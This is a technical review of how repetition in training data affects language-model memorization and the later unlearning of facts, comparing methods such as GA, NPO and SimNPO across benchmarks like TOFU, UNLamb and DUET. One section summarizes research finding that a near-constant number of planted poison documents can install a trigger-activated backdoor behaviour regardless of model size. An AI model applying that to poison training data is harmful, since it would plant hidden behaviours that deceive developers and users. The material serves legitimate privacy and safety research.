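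Near-duplicates are common even in cleaned data. In SlimPajama, a corpus whose developers had removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed in about 10% of their tokens. If each near-duplicate counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, the effective number of copies is about 2,800. This estimate is rough, because the experiments used far fewer copies and a near-duplicate may count for more or less at such high numbers.

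The earlier paper *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) searched the Pile, the training corpus for the models in the GPT-Neo curves. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Some passages on those curves therefore had more effective copies than Carlini and colleagues counted, so the number of copies at which extraction becomes likely may be higher than the curves suggest. The general rise with repetition is not in doubt, since the planted-text experiments also found it.

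### Relative and absolute frequency

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that planting harmful material in training data did not become harder as the corpus grew, so more clean data does not always dilute the effect of planted text. The planted documents taught a model an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Nearly the same number of documents was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

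The results may differ because dilution appeared in *Hubble* when the corpus grew and the model stayed the same size, while in the poisoning experiments the models and their corpora grew together. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize from fewer copies. A larger model's extra capacity might therefore offset the extra data, leaving the required number of poisoned documents about the same. If so, dilution offers little protection when developers enlarge the model and corpus together, as they usually do.

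The experiments also differed in what the models had to learn. Every planted document in the poisoning experiments taught the same simple association, and little or nothing in the clean data was likely to contradict it. To reproduce a passage, a model has to get dozens of particular words right, and other training text will often make different words more likely. A biographical fact falls between the two, because it is short but resembles thousands of facts about other people. This would explain why relative frequency seems to matter more for passages and facts than for a distinctive behaviour, but neither study tested the explanation.

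*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that planting material as the same share of training tokens can have different effects, depending on the model's size and how far training has progressed. Continued training on clean data also weakened the planted behaviours somewhat in the near-constant-number experiments. Researchers would need to vary absolute number, share and spacing independently to separate their effects, using models of several sizes and testing both passages and behaviours.

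### Protection from deduplication, dilution and ordering

Deduplication mainly protects text with a moderate number of near-identical copies, which is a serious limitation because heavily repeated text is the easiest to extract. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the same web corpus with and without deduplication. For sequences that originally had fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated strings of 50 tokens cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies. Sequences with at least 408 copies remained the most extractable, probably because the procedure had missed many variants.

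Small changes can defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. Shilov and colleagues found that replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token text was enough to avoid a filter for repeated strings of 50 tokens. In the example of Marta Velin, the singer whose leaked address appears on 4,000 spam pages, deduplication would work well if every page carried the same list, but many copies could survive if each site shuffled the entries or changed a few of them. Filters that compare whole documents would also miss repetition within a page, such as the Reddit links in GPT-2's data.

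Deduplication also leaves in paraphrases, which the *Hubble* results suggest can make a fact easier to recall than identical copies do. A developer who wants to keep a common hazardous fact out of a model therefore has to filter the training data by subject.

Dilution can help with text that appears only once, which deduplication leaves in place. But it requires much more training, and it may fail if the model also grows. Wei and colleagues also recommend placing sensitive data early in training, but a developer who knows which texts are sensitive, as this requires, could leave them out. Early placement makes more sense for material that is useful but shouldn't be recited, such as books under copyright.

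Models may not fully forget heavily repeated text, even when it appears only early in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions early in a training run, then trained on roughly 150 billion more tokens. Much of the model's advantage on those questions disappeared, but it was still detectable for questions planted 144 times. Questions planted four times also showed a small effect, which Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute to differences between the groups of questions.

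Text that a model has seen only once usually can't be extracted word for word, at least from models of the sizes tested here. But a single copy of a test question still raised the *Hubble* models' accuracy on three benchmarks when they trained on the smaller corpus, and Bordt and Pawelczyk could detect single canaries made of rare tokens. The risk is probably greater if the text is unusual, the model is large or the exposure comes late in training.

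## Unlearning experiments in which the number of training exposures is known

In a few unlearning studies, researchers know roughly how often the model saw each fact because they either wrote the training data themselves or searched the public data of an open model. Most of the results suggest that facts with more exposures are harder to remove. But in nearly every comparison, the frequent facts also differed in some other way, such as having more varied wording.

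### Four unlearning losses

Most unlearning methods in these studies train the model further, and they differ mainly in the loss, the number that training reduces. In the formulas below, p is the probability the current model assigns to an answer given the question, p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens.

Gradient ascent (GA) minimizes the log probability of the answers in the forget set:

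L(GA) = average over the forget set of log p

Gradient difference (GD) adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ that sets how much the retained answers count:

L(GD) = L(GA) − λ × (average over the retain set of log p)

The GA loss has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that can't fall below zero. The method, NPO, compares the current model with the original one:

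L(NPO) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The setting β controls how soon the push fades as p drops below p₀. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into GA. SimNPO, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, leaves out the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer:

L(SimNPO) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + p^(β/|y|))

The full SimNPO formula includes a margin, γ, which researchers usually set to zero. Both methods usually add the same retain term as GD.

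### Why a model's confidence could matter

A short calculation suggests why a well-learned fact might resist these methods. It is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If z is the correct answer's logit and the sum runs over all possible answers, then

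log p = z − log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Let p be the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and z that answer's logit. Gradient ascent (GA) pushes z down in proportion to the derivative of log p with respect to z, which is 1 − p. At the first step, this derivative is 0.001 for a fact with p = 0.999 and 0.7 for a fact with p = 0.3, so the push on the second fact is 700 times as large.

The push grows as p falls. Suppose each step lowers the correct logit by exactly 1 − p and leaves the others unchanged. The weakly held fact drops below 1% after five steps. The strongly held fact takes about 1,000 steps, and about 900 of those are needed to go from 0.999 to 0.99. The table gives the size of the push at different points, with β set to 1 for NPO.

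| Current p | GA | NPO, fact that started at 0.999 | NPO, fact that started at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

GA can therefore fail in two opposite ways. If training is short or gentle, it barely affects facts the model is confident about. If training continues long enough to remove such a fact, GA keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength afterward. This can damage the rest of the model, because all facts share the same weights. In a forget set that mixes common and rare facts, the rare ones would reach this stage long before the common ones were affected.

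Real training is more complicated. Most answers have several tokens, and a change to the weights moves many logits at once. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale their steps, so a small gradient doesn't always produce a small change in the weights. But when the loss includes a retain term, the forget set's gradient may still have little effect on the update if it is much smaller than the retain set's.

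Zhang and colleagues did observe the collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then unlearned some of the authors. When they removed 1% of the data, GA reached its best result at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. They also proved, for a simple classifier, that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO.

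NPO has a different weakness, shown in the last two columns of the table. When both facts have fallen to a probability of 0.1, NPO pushes the weakly held one almost three times as hard, because the strength of its push depends on how far each fact has fallen from its own starting probability. SimNPO's push depends only on the current probability. For a one-token answer, its pushes are almost the same as those in the third column, whatever the fact's starting probability.

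Fan and colleagues split a TOFU forget set in two and trained the model on only one half. They then applied unlearning to both halves together. Their score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, so a higher score is better. NPO scored 0.00 on the half the model had trained on and 0.47 on the other half, whereas SimNPO scored 0.70 on both.

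This supports the idea that confidence matters, at least for NPO. However, the second half was an imperfect comparison, because the model scored only 0.01 on it before any unlearning, despite never having trained on those authors. Training on the first half had apparently changed its answers about them too.

Answer length also affected NPO's score, which was 0.58 on the half of the original forget set with shorter answers and 0.81 on the half with longer ones. Many private facts, such as phone numbers, are short. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that models unlearned with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their general ability, because nothing in the forget loss limits this drift. Fan and colleagues found slightly less damage with SimNPO than with NPO.

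### Biographies shown ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues ran the most direct test of how frequency affects unlearning. They trained GPT-2 models of 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, modelled on the biographies used by Allen-Zhu and Li. One group of about 1,670 people appeared ten times as often as the rest. To teach the models to answer questions about the people, the training data also included questions and answers for half of them, none from the groups to be unlearned.

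By the end of training, the models could complete the biographies almost perfectly and answered about 80% of questions about people for whom they had seen no questions in training. The repeated group reached that level sooner but ended up close to the others, so any later difference between the groups must come from how firmly the models stored the facts rather than how well they could recall them.

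The researchers then unlearned one type of fact at a time, such as employers, for either the repeated group or a rare group of the same size. For unlearning, they trained only on questions and answers, and used the biographies only for testing. When they applied GA to the 20-million-parameter model, the ROUGE-L score for question answering fell below 20% in both groups. Questions alone would have shown no effect of frequency. But when the model had to complete a biography, it scored about 20 percentage points higher on the repeated group than on the rare one. SimNPO gave a similar result.

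Some of the apparent forgetting was general damage to question answering. For people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, question answering fell by about 25% and biography completion by only 10%. It seems the model partly lost the ability to recall facts when asked questions, and that this hid how much it still knew about the repeated group.

The 1 − p illustration only partly fits these results. It predicts that question-answering performance should fall more slowly for the repeated group, but it fell at similar rates for both groups. The models had never trained on these questions, so they may not have been very confident in their answers for either group, which could explain the similar rates. The difference did appear on the biographies, which the models had trained on directly.

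Refusal training was the exception. It showed no frequency effect because it removed almost nothing, with biography completion above 98% in both groups. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized the reply "I don't know", which had never appeared in their training data.

Larger models kept more of the biographies while losing the ability to answer questions about them. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete removal gets harder as models grow, but the training settings also changed with size. The two larger models were trained with a learning rate 2.5 times lower than the two smaller ones and with more weight on the retain set. Either change could have preserved more of the biographies. This problem does not affect the comparison between repeated and rare groups, because each model used the same settings for both.

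The biographies in the rare group were also not very rare, because each model went through its data 100 times. It therefore saw every biography at least 100 times and the repeated ones at least 1,000 times. The models also had far more capacity than they needed. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, 10,000 such biographies contain about half a million bits, while even the smallest model could store about 20 million bits at 100 exposures. A model trained on web text has to store rare facts alongside far more material, so it may retain them much less securely.

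The experiment also varied the wording along with the number of repetitions. Krishnan and colleagues repeated each biography by rewriting it with newly chosen sentence templates, so the repeated group had about ten wordings per person and the rare group had one. Varied wording makes stored facts easier to use, so it could help a model complete an unlearned biography in a new wording. The 20-point difference is therefore the combined effect of repetition and varied wording.

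### Common and rare facts in OLMo

In the second part of the study, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B. They built three sets of questions, on the capitals of countries and territories, book authors, and a mixture of Wikipedia facts from the ZSRE benchmark. They sorted each set by co-occurrence count in Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus. They then made the model unlearn either the most frequent third or the least frequent third, or 100 facts from that third, and used facts from the middle third as the retain set.

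| Fact set | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| ZSRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

The study tested each fact in two ways. The model first answered reworded questions freely. Then, after ten worked examples, it judged whether the answer given with a question was true or false. The second test is easier because the model only has to recognize the fact.

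For the same loss of general ability, free-answer performance fell less on frequent facts than on rare ones. In some runs, it fell substantially on the frequent facts, but performance on the true/false test stayed above 99%. So a model that no longer names Beijing when asked for China's capital may still judge "Beijing" to be correct. Performance on the rare facts fell further on both tests.

As Krishnan and colleagues describe the true/false test, it pairs every question with its correct answer, so a model that had drifted toward saying "true" would score well without knowing the facts. Such a bias wouldn't explain why the model scored lower on rare facts, but the possibility makes the 99% score on frequent facts weaker evidence that the model still knew them.

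Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across all their runs, but their accounts of the individual book runs mention it only in free answers for GA and only in true/false judgments for refusal training. Books also had the smallest ratio between the two groups. For capitals and ZSRE, refusal training showed a frequency effect, unlike in the GPT-2 models. OLMo's pretraining data presumably contained "I don't know" many times, so the model did not have to memorize the phrase as a new string.

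The effect on general ability also depended on the test used. Open question answering got worse as unlearning continued, while scores on multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed. Krishnan and colleagues also found that models collapsed more often than they forgot the facts properly, so the team had to search for settings that avoided collapse. This is consistent with a narrow range between too little pressure and too much.

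The main difficulty with the OLMo experiments is that frequency was correlated with subject matter. In the ZSRE set, the most frequent facts include the name of Jesus's mother and the continents that contain Canada, Mozambique and Libya. The rare ones include the publisher of *Pac-Man Pinball Advance* and the TV channel that showed *Football This Week*. There are only a few continents, and much other text implies which one Canada is in. A model could work out such an answer again from related facts, which would make the answer hard to remove even if no page had stated it directly.

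Capitals are a fairer comparison, since every question asks for the same relation. But France and China have many more connected facts than Kiribati and the Marshall Islands, so frequency is still confounded with the number of connections. Matching facts on both relation and number of connections would help, though frequent facts with few connections may be hard to find.

Some of the counts are also too low. One of the "rare" book facts is that Shakespeare wrote *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, with a count of 128. Few people use the full title, so the count misses nearly every page that says Shakespeare wrote *Othello*. *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* is also in the rare group, probably because the search required the author's middle initial. Such errors put well-known facts in the rare group, which would tend to make the frequency effect look smaller than it is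 and may partly explain the mixed results on books.

### Repetition, paraphrase and mixed passages

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) studied how the wording of training data affects the later removal of facts. They fine-tuned three existing models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on invented facts. One dataset had 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 people, and the other was an extended version of TOFU. In the basic version, each fact appeared in a single text. In the others, the facts to be removed, the facts to be kept, or both appeared in three paraphrases.

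They unlearned with GA, GD and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. They scored each run by how fast the target facts disappeared compared with the retained facts. A score of 0.5 means that both disappeared at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective unlearning. The table gives results for GA when the forget set contained one new wording of each fact.

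| Training data | Llama2-7B, family facts | Gemma2-2B, family facts | Llama2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three paraphrases of target facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three paraphrases of retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three paraphrases of all facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages that mix target and retained facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
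| Passages with one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | – |

Paraphrasing only the target facts made removal less selective in 23 of the 24 comparisons across models, datasets and methods, although some differences were as small as 0.01. In the remaining comparison, removal was more selective by 0.01. Paraphrasing only the retained facts generally made removal more selective.

When every fact had three paraphrases, removal was usually slightly more selective than when every fact had one text. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases make the model store facts in a more organized way, so they are easier to remove separately. A simpler explanation is that the retained facts became harder to damage. For Gemma, paraphrasing only the retained facts helped more than paraphrasing everything. If the simpler explanation is right, selectivity depends on how well the model knows the target relative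 to the facts around it, not on how well it knows the target in absolute terms.

That also matters for the OLMo results, because their retain set always came from the middle third by frequency, so the frequent targets had more exposures than the retained facts and the rare targets had fewer. Common facts might have looked easier to remove if the retained facts had been as frequent as the targets.

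A relative score can also hide how much a removal damages the retained facts. In the Llama model trained on single texts about families, the average probability of completing a fact correctly in a new wording was 0.47 before unlearning. When GA had lowered this probability to 0.1 for the target facts, it had fallen to 0.16 for the retained facts. With paraphrases of everything, it was 0.15 for the retained facts at the same point, so paraphrasing no longer helped.

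Like the GPT-2 experiment, this one doesn't separate repetition from variety. The Llama models went through the data five times, so a fact with one text had five exposures and a fact with three paraphrases had fifteen. Neither study included a third group with one text repeated fifteen times, which would have separated the two. Some evidence suggests that variety matters by itself. Llama models trained on single texts fitted their training sentences about as well as models trained on paraphrases, with average probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92, but did worse on new wordings of the same facts, with 0.47 compared with 0.68. The ten extra exposures could also have contributed to that difference.

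The largest effect in the study came from how the training text combined facts, not from the number of exposures. When Wu and colleagues put all of a person's facts into one flowing paragraph and then tried to remove a few of them, the retained facts usually disappeared about as fast as the targets. GA on the TOFU facts in Llama was an exception, at 0.58. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph restored most of the selectivity. Removing everything about a person, so that no paragraph contained both targeted and retained facts, also helped, but less.

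So two facts with the same exposure count can differ a lot in how cleanly a developer can remove them. Marta Velin's address appears in a list with a separate entry for each person, which should make it easier to isolate than a detail mentioned throughout her biography. But its 4,000 copies would make it harder to remove cleanly. Nobody has measured how the two effects combine.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

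Wu and colleagues taught their models every fact through fine-tuning, just before unlearning. They say this suits cases where a company adds private data to an existing model, and they leave pretraining for future work. The results may be too optimistic for knowledge from pretraining.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in two models that take both images and text. They unlearned real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining, and invented ones that they had added by fine-tuning. With NPO and identical settings, performance on the invented faces and landmarks dropped sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

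They give a theoretical reason for the difference. A developer can always undo fine-tuning by going back to the earlier weights, which preserves what the model knew before. They prove that removing pretrained knowledge, however, must damage other knowledge, under certain assumptions about how the two are connected. In their tests on one model, GD cut accuracy on a set of image questions about the targets from 75% to 4%, but accuracy on retained subjects also fell, from 72% to 48%.

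However, famous faces and landmarks are also far more frequent in training data than newly invented facts, so the slower decline could be due to frequency, pretraining or both. The timing of the exposures may also matter, since the *Hubble* models lost texts that appeared only early in training. Researchers could test the effect of frequency by planting facts of the same type at several exposure counts during the same stage of pretraining, then unlearning them.

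The same paper shows how much unlearning results depend on the training settings. It compared RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set, with a form of GA that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retained data. RMU clearly outperformed this form of GA at a learning rate of 0.00001 but did clearly worse at 0.00005. Comparing frequent and rare facts at a single setting could mislead in a similar way, since frequent facts might only need stronger or longer training. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking measurements throughout unlearning. Krishnan and colleagues compare the OLMo groups at equal loss of general ability, which also helps.

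Exposure count is unlikely to explain all the variation in how hard facts are to unlearn. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that hard-to-remove examples rely on longer pathways that end closer to the model's output, while easy ones rely on shorter, earlier pathways. It is an open question whether frequent facts tend to have the longer pathways. The unlearning algorithm may also matter, since some indirect tests suggest that the order of difficulty can reverse between algorithms.

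Hardly any of these experiments tried to remove a fact that a model had seen only once or twice. The rare biographies, books and ZSRE facts all had at least 100 exposures or co-occurrences. Some of the capitals had counts as low as one, but the results don't report them separately. Wu and colleagues' single texts had only five to eight exposures, but these came at the very end of training. Benchmarks such as UNLamb and DUET, which sort real facts by popularity, cover a wider range of facts but without known exposure counts.

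## Unlearning benchmarks that sort real facts by popularity

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, built UNLamb, a set of 11,600 questions about real people, places and things. They ranked the questions by the average monthly views of the Wikipedia article about each question's subject, then had models unlearn facts from the top or bottom of the ranking.

The ranking is rough because every fact about a subject gets the same score. The paper lists the atomic number of hassium as an example of a rare fact. Few people look up hassium, but every recent periodic table gives its number.

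### Results at equal settings

Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on all the questions and answers. They then used GA, GD, NPO or RMU to unlearn either the least popular 10% of the facts or the most popular 10% (1,160 facts each). The middle 80% was the retain set. Every run used the same learning rate and made two passes through its forget set. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for LLaMA-3.1 8B and Gemma 7B.

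| Model and method | Rare targets | Retained facts | Popular targets | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| LLaMA, GA | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| LLaMA, GD | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| LLaMA, RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |
| Gemma, before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
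| Gemma, GA | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, GD | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are much harder to unlearn. The Gemma results fit this conclusion: GA, GD and NPO barely lowered the scores on popular facts but cut the scores on rare ones by 30% to 46%. The LLaMA results for GD and RMU also fit. But GA and NPO removed far more of LLaMA's popular facts than of its rare ones, and unlearning the popular facts damaged the retained facts more. The paper presents Gemma as confirming the LLaMA results, although the two models show opposite patterns for GA and NPO.

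The results also depend on the size of the forget set. With 5% of the questions in the forget set, LLaMA still scored 0.905 on rare targets and 0.993 on popular ones after GA. At 15%, GA reduced every score to zero, including those on retained facts. A larger forget set means more training steps, so the 10% runs probably ended while the model was partway through collapsing, when a small initial difference between rare and popular facts can produce a large gap in scores. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

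### The cost of removing popular facts

"Harder to remove" could mean that a fact survives a given amount of unlearning, or that removing it does more damage elsewhere. On LLaMA, the results for GA and NPO contradict the claim in the first sense. Testing it in the second sense requires comparing rare and popular facts at equal damage. Borisiuk and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their GD results allow it because they varied λ, the weight GD gives to retained answers.

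| λ | Rare targets | Retained facts | Popular targets | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At a λ of 0.3, the retained facts scored 0.94 in both cases, while the popular targets had fallen to 0.68 and the rare ones to 0.77. So GD removed more of the popular facts for the same damage to the retained ones. The popular facts were also much more sensitive to λ. Between the lowest and highest λ, their score went from 0.23 to 0.98, while the rare facts went from 0.71 to 0.82. A developer who guesses λ slightly wrong will either leave the popular facts in place or badly damage the facts the model should retain.

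For LLaMA, it is more accurate to say that popular facts have a narrower range of workable settings. Borisiuk and colleagues say this too, but their results contradict their further claim that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings. In one 15% run at a third of the usual learning rate, GA halved the score on popular facts, from 0.999 to 0.499, and left the score on rare facts at 0.941.

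The damage was also uneven. After GA removed popular facts, the model scored 0.318 on other questions about the same subjects, compared with 0.409 on the whole retain set. Scores on general tests hardly changed, with LLaMA falling only from 0.670 to 0.659 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This suggests that much of the damage was the loss of facts the model had just learned during fine-tuning.

### Rare facts the model had only just learned

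Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 0.051 on the rarest 15% of the questions and 0.536 on the most popular 15%. Fine-tuning raised both scores to nearly 1, so it contributed about 95% of the final score on rare facts and a little under half of the final score on popular facts. Most of the rare knowledge that the experiment removed was therefore knowledge the researchers had just added.

The main confound in UNLamb is that its two groups of facts differ in where the model learned them as well as in popularity. Chew and colleagues found that in image-and-text models, newly taught knowledge fell much faster than pretrained knowledge. UNLamb's rare facts might therefore be easy to remove from Gemma even if popularity made no difference.

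The original scores also change how the LLaMA results look. GA left the rare facts at 0.633, about twelve times the model's score before it had ever seen the benchmark. None of the four methods came close to restoring its original ignorance. The popular facts ended at 0.191 under GA and 0.411 under NPO, both below the original 0.536, so these runs must have removed or suppressed some pretrained knowledge too. (The original scores are for the 15% groups, which contain the 10% groups, so the comparison is approximate.)

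Fine-tuning doesn't reliably make a model know rare facts as well as popular ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that unlearning researchers often assume the model fully knows the target facts, though it may only partly know rare entities even after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.46 on UNLamb's rare facts, half its score on the popular ones.

The same problem undermines the paper's claim that popularity matters more as models grow. After the same fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.160 on rare facts and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.211, so unlearning had little to remove. A fair test of size would train each model until it knew rare and popular facts about equally well.

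### Facts the model already knew

*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second benchmark, DUET, that largely avoids this confound. Another version of the work, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, calls it DUAL. The team started with 57,000 facts from Wikidata and kept the 28,600 for which LLaMA-3.1-8B already gave an answer similar to the correct one. They measured each fact's popularity by counting the Wikipedia links of its subject and answer.

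The filter was fairly lenient. In the main experiment, on facts about cities, the original LLaMA's accuracy, as graded by a second language model, was 0.915 on popular facts and 0.584 on rare ones. Some of DUET's rare questions are also easy to guess. One asks what cowpunk is a subclass of (punk music), and another asks who founded Welch's (Thomas Bramwell Welch).

DUET's most useful feature is its comparison of LLaMA-3.1-8B as released, which learned the facts in pretraining, with the same model after fine-tuning on all of DUET. The table shows the results of using GA to unlearn 482 rare or 482 popular city facts from each version. Before unlearning, judged accuracy on retained facts was 0.839 in the pretrained version and 0.862 in the fine-tuned one.

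| Version and target | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Judged accuracy before | Judged accuracy after | Retained facts after (judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.691 | 0.476 | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.766 | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.804 | 0.752 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.987 | 0.350 | 0.773 | 0.507 | 0.842 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.935 | 0.206 | 0.862 | 0.261 | 0.555 |

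Fine-tuning reversed which facts lost more accuracy. Judged accuracy fell more on rare facts than on popular ones in the pretrained version (0.22 versus 0.11), but more on popular facts in the fine-tuned version (0.60 versus 0.27). The same reversal occurred with GD and NPO. It also appeared in a smaller test on facts from many domains, where final ROUGE-L scores were higher on popular facts than on rare ones in the pretrained version and lower in the fine-tuned version. The paper gives no starting scores for that test.

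This helps reconcile the earlier results. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts were harder to remove from OLMo, which had learned them in pretraining, and the pretrained model in DUET showed the same pattern. The LLaMA model in UNLamb had just been fine-tuned on the benchmark, and under GA and NPO it lost more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, as DUET's fine-tuned model did. UNLamb's Gemma model doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because it learned much less from fine-tuning.

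Even in the pretrained version, it's unclear whether removing popular facts does more damage to retained facts than removing rare ones. For each point of judged accuracy lost on the retained facts, GA lowered accuracy on the targets by about 1.3 points, whether they were rare or popular. With GD, the drop was 2.5 points for rare targets and 1.2 for popular ones, while with NPO it was 2.5 for rare targets and 7.6 for popular ones. These ratios are crude, since damage may not grow in proportion to forgetting, but they don't consistently show more damage from removing popular facts.

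The fine-tuning method used to teach the facts can affect unlearning as much as their popularity does. The main models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On these models, NPO cut the ROUGE-L score on popular facts from 0.935 to 0.364. On models with all weights fine-tuned, NPO with the same settings left that score at 0.997. At twice the learning rate, GD cut the fully fine-tuned models' score on popular facts to 0.044 but left their score on rare facts at 0.942.

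Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the facts to be removed before unlearning them, because this makes forgetting smoother and easier to tune. For popular facts, the procedure lowered accuracy from its original 0.915 to 0.261 with GA. For rare facts, the final accuracy was between 0.507 and 0.572, depending on the method, compared with 0.584 for the released model before fine-tuning, so unlearning mostly removed what fine-tuning had added. Using the procedure on private or hazardous information would also require a developer to teach the model the information it was meant to forget.

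*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) also found that the source of the knowledge matters. Basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, and knowledge editing on pretrained knowledge.

### A score that rose during unlearning

In DUET, GA unexpectedly raised the pretrained model's ROUGE-L score on popular facts from 0.766 to 0.918, and GD and NPO raised it by similar amounts. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal acted as further training on familiar facts, which would mean that unlearning can strengthen the knowledge it is supposed to remove.

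The judged accuracy suggests that GA may instead have moved the model's wording closer to the benchmark's format while making its knowledge slightly worse. Before unlearning, the model was right more often than its ROUGE-L score suggested, probably because many of its correct answers used different words from the benchmark's. For example, it might have written "the US" where the benchmark had "United States of America". After GA, its answers shared more words with the benchmark's, but the judge found fewer of them correct (0.804, down from 0.915).

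GD could teach the format directly, because it includes ordinary training on retained answers. It's harder to see how GA and NPO would, since they used only the forget set in these experiments. Comparing sample answers from before and after unlearning would probably settle the question.

The researchers also measured where the correct answer's token ranked among all possible next tokens. For popular facts, GA slightly worsened its average rank, from 34 to 42, which doesn't suggest relearning. But this measure isn't very reliable, because in the fine-tuned model the average rank for rare facts improved from 111 to 50 while the answers got much worse.

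The rise may also depend on the model. Under GA, the pretrained Gemma's ROUGE-L score on popular facts fell from 0.698 to 0.032, and its judged accuracy fell from 0.561 to 0.148. Accuracy on retained facts also fell, from 0.562 to 0.224, so GA damaged Gemma quite broadly.

### Invented authors, famous people and everyone else

The best-known tests of unlearning use famous or invented people, but requests to delete personal data will often come from real people who are not famous. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the set of 200 invented authors, the de facto unlearning testbed for language models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed it to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They expect people to request deletion mainly when the data about them is rare, and they are optimistic that models can forget such people without much damage.

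The authors in TOFU's questions resemble a person mentioned in only one Wikipedia article, since nothing else in the training data mentions them. But the model trains on 20 questions and answers about each author, five times over, right at the end of its training. The person in the Wikipedia article might appear once, in the middle of pretraining, in a form that looks nothing like the test questions. The model may know that person much less well than it knows a TOFU author, or not at all.

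Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU tests only fine-tuned knowledge. They chose this design because it lets them control the model's exposure to the facts and train, with little compute, a comparison model that never saw the forget set. None of the four methods they tried made a model forget even two authors well enough to pass their statistical test, although later methods have done better.

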